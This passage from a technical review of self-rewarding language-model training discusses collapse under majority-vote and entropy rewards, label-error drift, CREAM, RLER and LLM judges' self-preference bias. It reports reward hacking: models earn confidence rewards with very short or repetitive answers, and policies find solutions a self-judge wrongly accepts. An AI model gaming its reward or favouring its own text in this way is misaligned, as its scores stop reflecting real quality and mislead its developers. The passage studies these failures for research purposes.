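$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 become 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11. This is also sharpening, although the ratio between the losing answers stays the same. He and colleagues prove that repeated updates bring $p$ to 1 if the majority answer stays the same. In practice they take only one gradient step at a time, so $p$ rises more slowly than in the formula.

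Early in training, the majority vote did as well as a reward based on the correct answers, or better. Later, the self-reward kept rising while accuracy fell. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, batch size, divergence penalty and number of samples per problem, but nearly every setting eventually got worse. With the most stable combination, collapse came after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The five rewards failed in different ways:

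| Reward | What earns a high score | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A final answer that most samples share | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high product of all token probabilities | Answers became very short |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |
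| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |

If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 20-token answer 0.12, so a reward based on the answer's total probability favours short answers. Averaging over tokens removes that advantage, but a model can then raise its score by repeating itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. A majority-vote reward is harder to exploit in these ways because it depends only on the final answer.

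He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using the trajectory-level entropy reward. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether or not that answer was right. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

The starting model mattered more than the settings. With the majority-vote reward, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. In a reasoning model of the same size from the Qwen family, the reward still agreed with the correct answers more than 80% of the time. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training on correct answers. He et al. therefore propose using the collapse step to choose a model for such training, since measuring it takes little compute. They say this method requires no correct answers, but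 they define the collapse step as the step at which the reward's accuracy falls below 1%, and measuring that accuracy requires correct answers.

One of their experiments is closer to a self-rewarding loop with a prompted judge. The model played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and judged whether its own solutions were correct. The reward's accuracy dipped around step 200, as the policy found solutions that the judge wrongly accepted, and then recovered to above 0.5. True performance kept rising, and the result was much better than with an entropy reward. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two judging prompts, while the version already trained to follow instructions succeeded with both. The experiment shows that a prompted judge can remain useful for longer than a confidence reward, but it tested only a task where checking a solution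 takes a little arithmetic.

### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

He et al. also trained on random subsets of their data for 600 steps each. The majority-vote reward stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the 32- and 512-problem runs with three random seeds and got the same result each time.

Training also stayed stable in another run, which used 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and the model still improved on two sets of competition problems. Those gains can't have come from correct labels. The model may have become better at giving answers in the required format, as in the experiments by Song and colleagues, or more confident on other problems where its leading answer was right. He and colleagues suggest that small datasets change the model only locally, while large ones change its general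 behaviour.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more specific explanation: problems share parameters, so training on one also changes the answers to others. In his simplified model, there are $N$ problems, each with the same two possible answers. Let $p_i$ be the probability of one of these answers to problem $i$, and $z_i$ its log-odds. With three samples per problem and a majority vote, the average change over time is

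$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle, \qquad F(z_i) = p_i(1-p_i)(2p_i-1)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\lambda$ is the strength of the coupling between problems, and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all of them. The first term sharpens each problem towards its own leading answer. The second moves all problems towards the same answer. If equally many problems lean each way, the second term is zero, but random sampling soon creates a small imbalance. While most probabilities lie between 0.21 and 0.79, that imbalance grows.

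The outcome depends on which happens sooner. Each problem gets only $1/N$ of the training, so with more problems each one takes longer to settle on its own answer, and the shared imbalance has more time to grow. Ding derives a critical number of problems,

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

where $\delta$ is now the size of the random imbalance, $a$ is the initial log-odds of the preferred answers and $F^*$ is the maximum of $F$. In simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$ and preferred answers that started at a probability of 0.62, the threshold was about 536 problems. Below it, accuracy stayed near its initial 80%. Above it, every problem ended with the same answer, accuracy fell to 50% and the self-reward rose to almost 1. (The closeness to the threshold that He and colleagues found is no evidence for the theory, because Ding chose the value of $\lambda$.) If the problems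 all start with confident answers, the model predicts no collapse at any size.

Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to say which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. Collapse was more common when there were more problems and when the starting model was less confident. Ding also tested a version of the network designed to cancel any shared push towards one answer. It never collapsed until Ding added such a push back, which is good evidence that coupling can cause collapse.

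The theory was much less successful at predicting which runs would collapse. Forecasts based on the untrained network's properties were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network with a predicted risk near zero collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding tested no pretrained language models.

Training can also push the answers to every prompt toward the same format or length. A similar effect may explain why answers grow longer in loops with a prompted judge, since a judge that prefers longer answers will favour them on every prompt. This is a guess, because Ding studied only majority votes.

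### Bonuses for rare answers

A common way to prevent collapse is to add a bonus for exploration, which keeps the model's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how large such a bonus has to be. Suppose the model writes $G$ answers to a problem, and an answer that appears $N_a$ times earns a bonus of $b\log(G/N_a)$ in addition to its majority-vote reward. Close to collapse, $G-1$ answers agree and one differs. The common answer then earns $1 + b\log\frac{G}{G-1}$ and the rare one earns $b\log G$. The rare answer earns more if

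$$b > \frac{1}{\log(G-1)}$$

which is 0.514 for groups of eight. Below this value, the leading answer keeps gaining probability.

The required size of the bonus also depends on where the algorithm adds it. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning method, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. When nearly all the answers agree, the standard deviation is small, so the division magnifies the majority-vote reward. A bonus added after the division is not magnified, so according to the theory it has to be about 2.7 times as large, or 1.375, to keep a varied set of answers from collapsing.

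Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems from MATH, chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed when at least 95% of the model's answers to it agreed, and excluded problems that were nearly unanimous from the start. After 200 steps without a bonus, 66% to 79% of problems had collapsed. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division kept this to at most 1.9% across all six runs. Adding the same bonus after the division made no clear difference, and 62% to 77% of problems collapsed.

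Preventing collapse did not make the model more accurate, however. A single answer was right 36.5% of the time with the bonus and 48.1% without it, compared with 35.4% before training. The bonus did keep right answers available, with at least one of 32 answers right for 71.0% of problems, against 56.1% without it. Hwang and Hwang prove that, for a single problem, exploration that treats all answers alike preserves their order. It can keep a right answer in the samples, but moving that answer past a wrong majority takes a signal that distinguishes right from wrong, such as an outside verifier.

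A separate reward model also chose the best of 32 answers from each model. Its choice was right for 60.3% of problems with the original model, 56.9% after training with the bonus and 52.6% after training without it. On these deliberately difficult problems, someone with a good outside judge would have done better to sample from the original model than to train it on its own votes.

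## How labelling errors build up over iterations

A self-rewarding loop can make a model worse long before the model collapses. *Reward drift* is a gap between the model's scores and the actual quality of its answers that widens over iterations. Suppose M1 scores its own answers 3.8 out of five on average and outside raters give them 3.6. If M3 scores its own answers 4.5 and the raters give them 3.5, the gap has grown from 0.2 points to 1.0.

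Some drift in the model's marks is harmless, because DPO uses only the order of the answers. Drift damages the next model when it changes which answer ranks higher, so label accuracy is a better warning sign than the average mark.

Researchers have tried to limit the build-up of labelling errors by comparing the rankings of successive models, pooling the votes of several models, and pairing answers from models at different stages of training. These methods remove some errors, but none can detect an error that all the models share.

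### One wrong label through two rounds

Suppose a user asks when a small town got its first railway station, and M1 can't give the correct date. Nine times out of ten it gives a rough period with a note that the date is uncertain, but otherwise it invents an exact date. The judge can't identify the correct date either, so it rewards directness, scoring the invented answer 4.33 and a cautious one 3.67. A script then labels the invented answer "chosen".

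When the judge wrongly prefers an answer with an invented date, DPO makes such answers more likely. Suppose M2 invents a date three times out of ten on this prompt and similar ones, up from one in ten. With four answers per prompt, the chance that at least one contains an invented date rises from 34% to 76%. The judge can now repeat its mistake on more than twice as many of these prompts, even if its standards have not changed.

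The model's standards as a judge may change too. If the loop ranks answers by the implicit reward, this happens automatically, because training on the pair raises that reward for the invented answer and for similar ones. If the model writes out its marks instead, the link is less direct, because DPO has trained it to write invented dates but not to give them high marks. But the same parameters produce both answers and marks, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiment with artificial errors, most of the later damage came from letting the judge change.

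### Random errors and errors tied to confidence

Wrong labels are much less harmful if they are random. If a fifth of labels are wrong at random, correct labels outnumber wrong ones four to one on every kind of prompt. The average update still points in the right direction, and more data makes the average more reliable.

Suppose a fifth of the labels are wrong because the judge always prefers invented dates. Every update on those prompts trains the model to invent dates, and more data from the same judge reinforces the error. The errors also grow as training makes the model more confident in the invented dates. Remedies designed for random errors may therefore not work.

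### How CREAM softens the labels

The original loop labels one answer "chosen" and another "rejected" even when the two are almost equally good. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *CREAM* that these forced choices are a main source of error, and that the model becomes overconfident by training on them as if they were certain. Several independent reward models would often disagree about such a pair, but a self-rewarding loop has none, so *CREAM* uses the model from the previous round instead.

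In each round, the current model writes five answers to each prompt. Both the current and the previous model rank these answers by implicit reward, with the initial model M0 as the reference. Kendall's correlation $\tau_x$ measures how well the two rankings for prompt $x$ agree, and the consistency rate $C$ is the average over all prompts, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$C = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{\tau_x + 1}{2}$$

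where $|D|$ is the number of prompts. Without ties, $C$ is simply the average share of answer pairs that both models put in the same order. The training loss then counts each preference pair in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w \succ y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l \succ y_w)$$

Suppose the current model ranks five answers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the previous model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The rankings differ on two of the ten pairs, so $\tau_x = (8-2)/10 = 0.6$ and the prompt contributes 0.8 to $C$. A second prompt with five agreements and five disagreements contributes 0.5. With only these two prompts, $C$ would be the average, 0.65. For the first prompt, answer 1 would still be "chosen" and answer 5 "rejected", but the loss would give this order a weight of 0.65 and the reverse order 0.35.

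The loss for a pair is lowest when the model's preference probability equals $C$. With $C = 0.65$, this happens when the two implicit rewards differ by $\log(0.65/0.35) \approx 0.62$. The ordinary DPO loss has no such minimum, so training keeps pushing the rewards apart. The soft label treats each label as having a 35% chance of being wrong, which is a sensible correction for random errors.

M0 is the reference model, so its implicit rewards are all zero, and in the first round Wang and colleagues rank responses by its log-probabilities instead. M0's and M1's rankings are likely to agree poorly, because M1's implicit reward is its log-probability minus M0's. Wang and colleagues report two values for CREAM's first comparison, 0.73 in one table and 0.39 in another, and describe 0.39 as acceptable. If training used 0.39, the loss gave more weight to the reversed order than to the original one,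 which is not how the method is meant to work.

### Results with Llama-3

Wang and colleagues started from a version of Llama-3 that could already follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on about 3,400 human-written examples to get M1 and then ran two rounds of each method. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The "plain loop" ranks answers by implicit reward and uses ordinary DPO, while the "prompted judge" uses written marks.

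| Test | M1 | Plain loop, M2 | Plain loop, M3 | Prompted judge, M2 | Prompted judge, M3 | CREAM, M2 | CREAM, M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 86.78 | 87.79 | 87.17 | 84.64 | 83.75 | 88.89 | 89.52 |
| ARC-Challenge | 80.14 | 80.38 | 81.23 | 76.79 | 76.28 | 80.89 | 83.36 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.40 | 87.80 | 87.30 | 80.40 | 80.20 | 88.00 | 90.20 |
| SIQA | 69.50 | 70.95 | 70.37 | 67.81 | 66.63 | 69.79 | 72.06 |
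| GSM8K | 78.39 | 78.01 | 77.48 | 78.47 | 78.99 | 81.04 | 81.73 |
| Average | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 77.62 | 77.17 | 81.72 | 83.37 |

With the plain loop, the model's results changed little over two rounds, although its GSM8K score fell in both. The prompted judge made the model worse on four of the five tests, which is consistent with other evidence that written scores help small models little. Adding CREAM's soft labels to the prompted judge raised the M3 average from 77.17% to 80.59%, barely above M1's.

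The differences grew in longer runs. By M6, the plain loop's average had fallen to 68.59% and its GSM8K score to 59.29%. CREAM's average peaked at 83.65% at M4 and was still 82.73% at M6. Errors can therefore build up slowly at first and then do a lot of damage, and a developer who stopped checking the plain loop after M3 would have missed most of its decline.

These tests are narrower than the open-ended requests in the original loop. Most have a single correct answer, and the training prompts included practice questions from the same five tests, without their answers. The paper reports only one run of each kind.

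It isn't certain that CREAM works by finding unreliable labels. Using a separate $C$ for each prompt gave 82.24% at M3, about a point less than using a single average, and one would expect the opposite if CREAM worked this way. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single prompt gives too noisy an estimate. A fixed value of $C$, which they chose by search, reached 81.29%, and a penalty on large differences between the two answers reached 81.81%, so softening the labels by an arbitrary amount was not enough to match the average.

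They also tried to rule out the simpler explanation that CREAM helps only because it weakens each update. Multiplying the ordinary DPO loss by 0.25 gave 81.32%. But this control is weak because they trained with AdamW, which rescales its steps and so largely cancels any constant factor in the loss. Lowering the learning rate would have been a better comparison.

### When successive models share an error

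CREAM assumes that a label is more trustworthy if two successive models agree on it. This is true if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each model labels 70% of pairs correctly and their errors are independent. They agree on 58% of pairs, and on those they are right 84% of the time. But if the second model copies the first, they agree on every pair and are still right only 70% of the time.

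Successive models are closer to the second case, because the current model starts from the previous one's parameters and trains on labels the previous one produced. In the railway example, M1 and M2 both prefer the invented date, so agreement is perfect and CREAM trains on the wrong label with full weight. Agreement also rises if the model merely changes less from round to round, and a model that stopped changing would have a $C$ of 1.

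The paper's figures suggest that M2 and M3 shared many errors. With CREAM, the two models ranked 92% of answer pairs in the same order, compared with 46% in the plain loop. Yet Wang and colleagues found that CREAM's rankings were at most 70% accurate, both on the model's own answers and on RewardBench. If the 92% agreement and 70% accuracy applied to the same pairs, M3 would be wrong on at least 30% of them and disagree with M2 on only 8%, so both models would be wrong on at least 22%. This is a rough estimate, because the figures come from different sets of pairs.

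Wang and colleagues partly tested the assumption by calculating $C$ in the first round with an outside reward model, aided by the tests' correct answers, instead of the previous model. This made almost no difference for Llama-3, with averages of 81.6% and 81.7%, but raised the weaker Llama-2's average from 48.8% to 50.2%. When the same outside model chose the preference pairs itself, Llama-2 reached 59.4% by M3, compared with 50.5% for CREAM and 40.1% for the plain loop. CREAM therefore prevented most of the damage to Llama-2 but could not supply the correct labels the model needed to improve much.

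### Measuring noise, coupling and over-reward

To study errors tied to confidence, one needs to know which rewards are wrong. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, used mathematics problems with known answers for this. Their models trained by reinforcement learning, mostly on rewards from their own votes, and the researchers used the correct answers to measure the errors in those rewards. They define three measures. The first is reward noise, the average distance between the reward $r_i$ that training uses for answer $i$ and the correct reward $r_i^*$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

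$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - r_i^*|$$

where $G$ is the number of answers to the problem. Policy-reward coupling measures how closely the rewards follow the policy's own opinion:

$$\rho_{\text{selfbias}} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - \tilde r_i|$$

where $\tilde r_i$ is the reward that the answer would get from its own policy's votes alone. The last measure shows whether the errors lean towards over-reward (too much reward for wrong answers) or under-reward (too little for right ones):

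$$\rho_{\text{symbias}} = \frac{\text{under-reward}}{\text{over-reward}} - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of right answers. The last term is the ratio that would result if errors struck right and wrong answers equally often. A negative value means a lean towards over-reward.

For example, take two problems with ten answers each and a majority-vote reward. On the first, nine answers are right and form the majority, so every reward is correct. On the second, six answers agree on a wrong result, three are right and one is wrong in another way. The six get a reward they don't deserve and the three right answers get nothing. Over both problems, reward noise is 9/20, or 0.45. Coupling is 1, because the rewards are the policy's own votes. Under-reward divided by over-reward is 3/6, or 0.5, while random errors would give 12/8, or 1.5, since 12 of the 20 answers are right. The last measure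 is therefore −1.0, a strong lean towards over-reward. (Tan and colleagues define it for a single problem, but the ratio has no value when a problem has no errors, as here with the first.)

A coupling of 1 does a great deal of harm on the second problem but none on the first. A more confident majority improves the rewards if its answer is right but worsens them if it is wrong, so high coupling is dangerous mainly on problems where the model is confidently mistaken.

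### What the measures showed during training

Tan and colleagues first varied the three quantities separately. They generated 375,000 arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on them, adding controlled errors to the correct rewards. More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and training collapsed beyond a certain noise level. At the same level of noise, errors that depended on the policy did much more harm than errors that did not. Over-reward also did more harm than under-reward, because it pushes the model towards wrong answers, while under-reward only weakens the push towards right ones.

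In experiments where the model supplied its own rewards, noise accumulated during training, the errors shifted towards over-reward, and accuracy stopped improving. Coupling was highest when the reward came from the model's votes. A prompted judge reduced coupling overall, but it could remain high on wrong answers, where it matters most.

A further experiment shows how much the unearned rewards cost. During training with majority votes, Tan and colleagues used the correct answers to repair a share of the errors:

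| Errors repaired | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6 |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6 |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4 |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1 |
| All over-rewards | 96.0 |
| All under-rewards | 74.8 |

Repairing 30% of the over-rewards helped slightly more than repairing every under-reward, but this does not compare equal numbers of errors. When a majority vote picks a wrong answer, at least as many responses gave that answer as gave the right one, so over-rewards are usually more common. The experiment with controlled errors matched the amount of noise, so it is better evidence that each over-reward does more harm. If only a few answers can be checked externally, both results suggest starting with those the model rewards most confidently.

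### Pooling the votes of several models

Their remedy, reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), replaces one model's votes with those of several. In the standard setting, two copies of a model start out identical and train on different problems, so they gradually come to make different mistakes. For each problem, RLER works as follows:

1. Each copy writes eight answers, and RLER averages the two distributions of final results.
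2. An answer's reward is a mixture of its share in this pooled distribution and a majority-vote reward. The more confident the copies are in the leading result, the more the vote counts.
3. RLER trains on only some of the answers. It keeps fewer answers with the leading result when the copies are unsure or disagree about it.

After training, a merging procedure combines the copies into one model. RLER needs about twice the memory of ordinary training, but Tan and colleagues estimate that it needs slightly less computation because it discards some answers before the update.

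In the reported results, RLER averaged 37.5% accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 35.3% for the best earlier self-rewarding method and 38.9% for training on true answers. These differences are 2.2 and 1.4 percentage points, or 6.2% and 3.6% in relative terms. A prompted judge did worst, lowering accuracy from 25.7% to 13.4%. The table gives average accuracy in the main setting and four others, all with two copies.

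| Model and task | Before training | Best other self-rewarding method | RLER | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 25.7 | 35.3 | 37.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mathematics | 13.5 | 14.5 | 16.2 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, general knowledge and reasoning | 48.7 | 54.8 | 55.1 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, arithmetic | 30.7 | 50.3 | 58.7 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, arithmetic | 41.5 | 60.4 | 69.2 | 93.2 |

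RLER led in every setting, but it came close to training on true answers only where true answers helped less. On arithmetic it remained 11.5 and 24.0 points behind. Tan and colleagues generated the arithmetic problems so that no model could have seen them during pretraining, which makes arithmetic the cleanest test of the five.

Most of RLER's benefit comes from pooling. With four copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic, pooling alone raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.6%, and adding RLER's other parts raised it to 71.5%. But pooling helps only when the copies make different mistakes. In the main setting, when the leading pooled result was wrong, reward noise among the answers RLER kept was still 50.5%, compared with 65.5% if it had kept them all. With two copies, RLER also lowered the share of arithmetic problems with at least one right answer in sixteen attempts from 89.2%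 to 72.2%, while training on true answers raised it to 95.5%.

### When chosen and rejected answers become alike

Even a judge whose ability doesn't change can make more errors in later rounds, because its task gets harder. As the policy improves, its worst answers improve too, so the two answers in a pair become more alike. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a self-rewarding loop on Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o-mini as the outside scorer. Over four iterations, the difference in score between chosen and rejected answers shrank by a factor of nine, and the model's internal representations of the two became more similar.

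Suppose random error in the judge's marks adds noise with a standard deviation of one point to the difference between two answers' marks. The judge then orders the pair correctly 96% of the time if the true difference is 1.8 points, but only 58% of the time if it shrinks to 0.2 points. CREAM addresses this same problem of forced choices, which gets worse by itself as training continues.

Wang and colleagues emphasise a different effect, on the strength of the training signal. The DPO gradient contains the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. They prove that

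$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\| \;\le\; K\,\|h_w - h_l\|$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the internal representations of the two answers and $K$ is a constant that depends on the pair. If the representations become identical, the update vanishes. They conclude that the loop then collapses, though in this case the model would simply stop learning. Their own ordinary loop did not get that far. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was still rising in the fourth iteration, from 17.54% to 19.92%. The signal may have weakened, but it had not disappeared.

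### Answers from past and future models

To keep the two answers apart, Wang and colleagues take them from models at different stages. Each iteration has two phases:

1. The current model and the initial fine-tuned model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model marks all fourteen. The chosen answer is the current model's best. The rejected answer is whichever of the fourteen has the lowest mark, which will often be one from the initial model.
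2. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the current model gives the best of these a higher mark than the chosen answer, it replaces the chosen answer. DPO then trains the current model again, from where it stood before the first phase, on the revised pairs.

Each iteration of Wang and colleagues' method requires two rounds of training, so they compared two iterations of it with four of the ordinary loop. With Llama-3.1-8B, their method had a raw win rate of 29.44% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.69% for the ordinary loop, and a length-controlled win rate of 27.94%, compared with 19.92%. On Arena-Hard the scores were 14.6% and 9.4%. The gain in length-controlled win rate was 12.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B but only 3.1 for Llama-3.1-70B, where the gain in raw win rate was less than a point. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama, their method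 had a raw win rate of 8.20%, compared with 3.42% for the ordinary loop, but the length-controlled win rates were almost the same, at 3.41% and 3.37%. Longer answers could explain why only the raw win rate improved much.

Most of the 8.0-point gain came from the past model. Using only its answers, without the future model, raised the length-controlled win rate for Llama-3.1-8B by 5.8 points, to 25.73%, after four iterations.

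Old answers are useful as rejected answers because they tend to be worse than new ones, so the judge is more likely to order the pair correctly. But they also differ in ways unrelated to quality, such as length. The initial model's AlpacaEval answers averaged 1,324 characters, while the ordinary loop's averaged 1,567 after one iteration and 1,882 after four. Pairing new answers with old ones can therefore teach the model to write longer answers, and with this method the average reached 2,063 characters.

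The method also doesn't correct the judge's systematic errors. If the judge favours invented dates, it will favour them in the future model's answers too. When Wang and colleagues replaced the self-judge with a 13-billion-parameter outside judge, both the ordinary loop and their own method improved considerably. A 6-billion-parameter outside judge did about as well as the model judging itself. A loop can therefore benefit from better judging as well as from keeping the answers apart.

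### Drift in opposite directions

Errors in a loop need not all grow. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied models that train repeatedly on generated text while their performance affects which data they receive next. For example, if a model serves one group of users badly, those users send fewer requests, and the next model has less data about them. The researchers simulated this feedback because they could not access data on real users' preferences. They tested both full retraining and fine-tuning in small steps.

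Wang and colleagues found that what they call preference bias increased across three tasks, while disparate bias decreased. Someone who tracked only disparate bias would have concluded that the loop was making the model fairer. These were not self-rewarding loops in the sense of the original method, so the result does not show which biases would grow in one, but it does show that one measure of bias can improve while another gets worse. To reduce the bias, Wang and colleagues use a reward to filter the generated text before training on it. In a self-rewarding loop, that reward would need to come from something other than the model, or the filter could let the model's own errors through.

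## Whether the judge favours its own writing

Self-preference, or self-bias, is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others. This is a worry for a self-rewarding loop because the judge marks almost only its own text. Measurements from 2026 range from strong self-preference in some models to the opposite in others. Inside a loop, the form of the bias matters as much as its size. If a judge adds the same bonus to everything its own model writes, the bonus cancels when it compares two of that model's answers, but a preference for the model's most typical text still affects the comparison.

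### Separating bias from quality

Suppose a judge compares 100 of its own answers with another model's and prefers its own 70 times. That could be correct, since a strong model often writes the better answer. If people prefer the judge's answers 62 times, the judge favours its own answers by 8 points more than people do. But if unrelated language models prefer those answers 67 times, 5 of the 8 points reflect a preference that the models share, and 3 are specific to the judge.

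Researchers therefore need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge and, ideally, other judges for comparison. Human labels are the most direct measure but also the most expensive. Cheaper options are to compare only answers that other models rate as equally good, or to choose tasks where a program can check the result. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as reference judges, and reports that both the style of the answers and the judge's post-training data affect self-preference. Żatuchin's review, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), reports that rewriting both answers in one style reduced the bias in *Beyond the Surface* by a third to a half. It also cites 2025 work in which most of strong judges' self-preference on checkable tasks was justified, because their answers were right.

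### Early findings from 2024

The best-known early experiment used news summaries by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed each model one of its own summaries next to one by another model or a person. They asked the model which was better, showing the pair in both orders, and averaged the probability it gave to its own summary. For any two of the models, these averages added up to more than 1. If both judges applied the same standard, the total would be exactly 1, with one judge giving its own summaries 0.6, for example, and the other 0.4. A higher total means that each judge rates its own summaries higher than the other judge does, regardless of which model writes better.

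Panickssery and colleagues also asked the models which summary they had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after fine-tuning on 500 examples. The fine-tuned models that recognised their own summaries more reliably also preferred them more strongly, which suggests that recognition causes the preference. In another test, they labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of the two datasets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to the summary with their own name. The swap made no clear difference on the other dataset, or for Llama 2 on either.

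The correlation between self-recognition and self-preference does not prove a causal link, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge. Models they fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. Fine-tuning for recognition also made the models more confident in their choices, which could move both measures away from 0.5 together. Two later studies that Żatuchin cites, from 2024 and 2025, found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

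A judge could also favour its own text without recognising it. According to Żatuchin's summary, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) that judges give higher scores to text with low *perplexity*, whoever wrote it. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, token by token. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1/0.8, or 1.25; at 0.6 it is 1.67. A model can usually predict its own text well, so a general bias towards predictable text would look like self-preference.

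In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), Wenda Xu and colleagues studied self-refinement, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, sometimes several times. They found that self-refinement amplifies self-bias in translation, constrained writing and reasoning, according to Guey and Bougault (2026) in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*. The finding does not carry over directly to a loop that retrains the model, because self-refinement changes only the answer.

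### Comparing answers of matched quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on 100 AlpacaEval prompts. Two outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, first scored every answer out of ten. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged such pairs in both orders, and only a choice that survived the swap counted as a firm preference. The bias of a judge is

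$$\beta = \rho - \rho^{\text{null}}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of pairs containing the judge's own answer in which it firmly prefers that answer. The baseline $\rho^{\text{null}}$ uses pairs by two other models, with one answer designated as the target, and is the share in which the judge firmly prefers the target.

LongCat-Flash-Chat had the largest positive bias. It firmly preferred its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a $\beta$ of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest negative bias, with 19.3% against 42.2%, for a $\beta$ of −0.229. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to zero. A value near zero does not always mean the judge is fair. Llama-3.2-3B had a $\beta$ of −0.001 because its choice almost always changed with the order of the answers.

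More capable judges were not reliably fairer. Yang and colleagues gave each of 20 models 100 pairs of answers that differed greatly in quality. Thirteen models picked the better answer at least 80 times, and LongCat-Flash-Chat did so most often, at 87. Of these 13, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four disfavoured themselves by more than 0.08, and three fell in between.

The design has two weaknesses. The outside judges' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the tolerance for a "matched" pair, so many pairs may not have been equally good. However, human experts agreed with the matching 79.8% of the time on deliberately difficult cases. The baseline also removes less than Yang and colleagues claim. It counts each pair of outside answers twice, once with each answer as the target, so $\rho^{\text{null}}$ is half the share of pairs on which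 the judge has a firm preference. This corrects for how often the judge is undecided, but not for which styles it prefers. A judge that favours bullet points in anyone's answers, and uses many itself, would still get a positive $\beta$.

To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues had the judge choose between the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then went with the majority of the five choices. They report that this reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in four models with high self-preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three improved much less, by between 10% and 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the 31.5%. The judges remained about as good at identifying clearly better answers. Asking them to explain their reasoning before the verdict, a common remedy for poor judging, sometimes made the bias slightly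 worse. Yang and colleagues did not test the method in training.

### A taste that models share

Żatuchin separated self-preference from shared taste by reanalysing an experiment from 2025. In the original experiment, Laurito and colleagues had five models write descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five models then chose between each of these descriptions and one by a person. Żatuchin fitted the share of choices $y_{ij}$ in which judge $j$ picked the text by writer $i$ as

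$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ measures how much all judges favour writer $i$, $b_j$ measures how much judge $j$ favours model-written text in general, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ is the judge's extra preference for its own writing.

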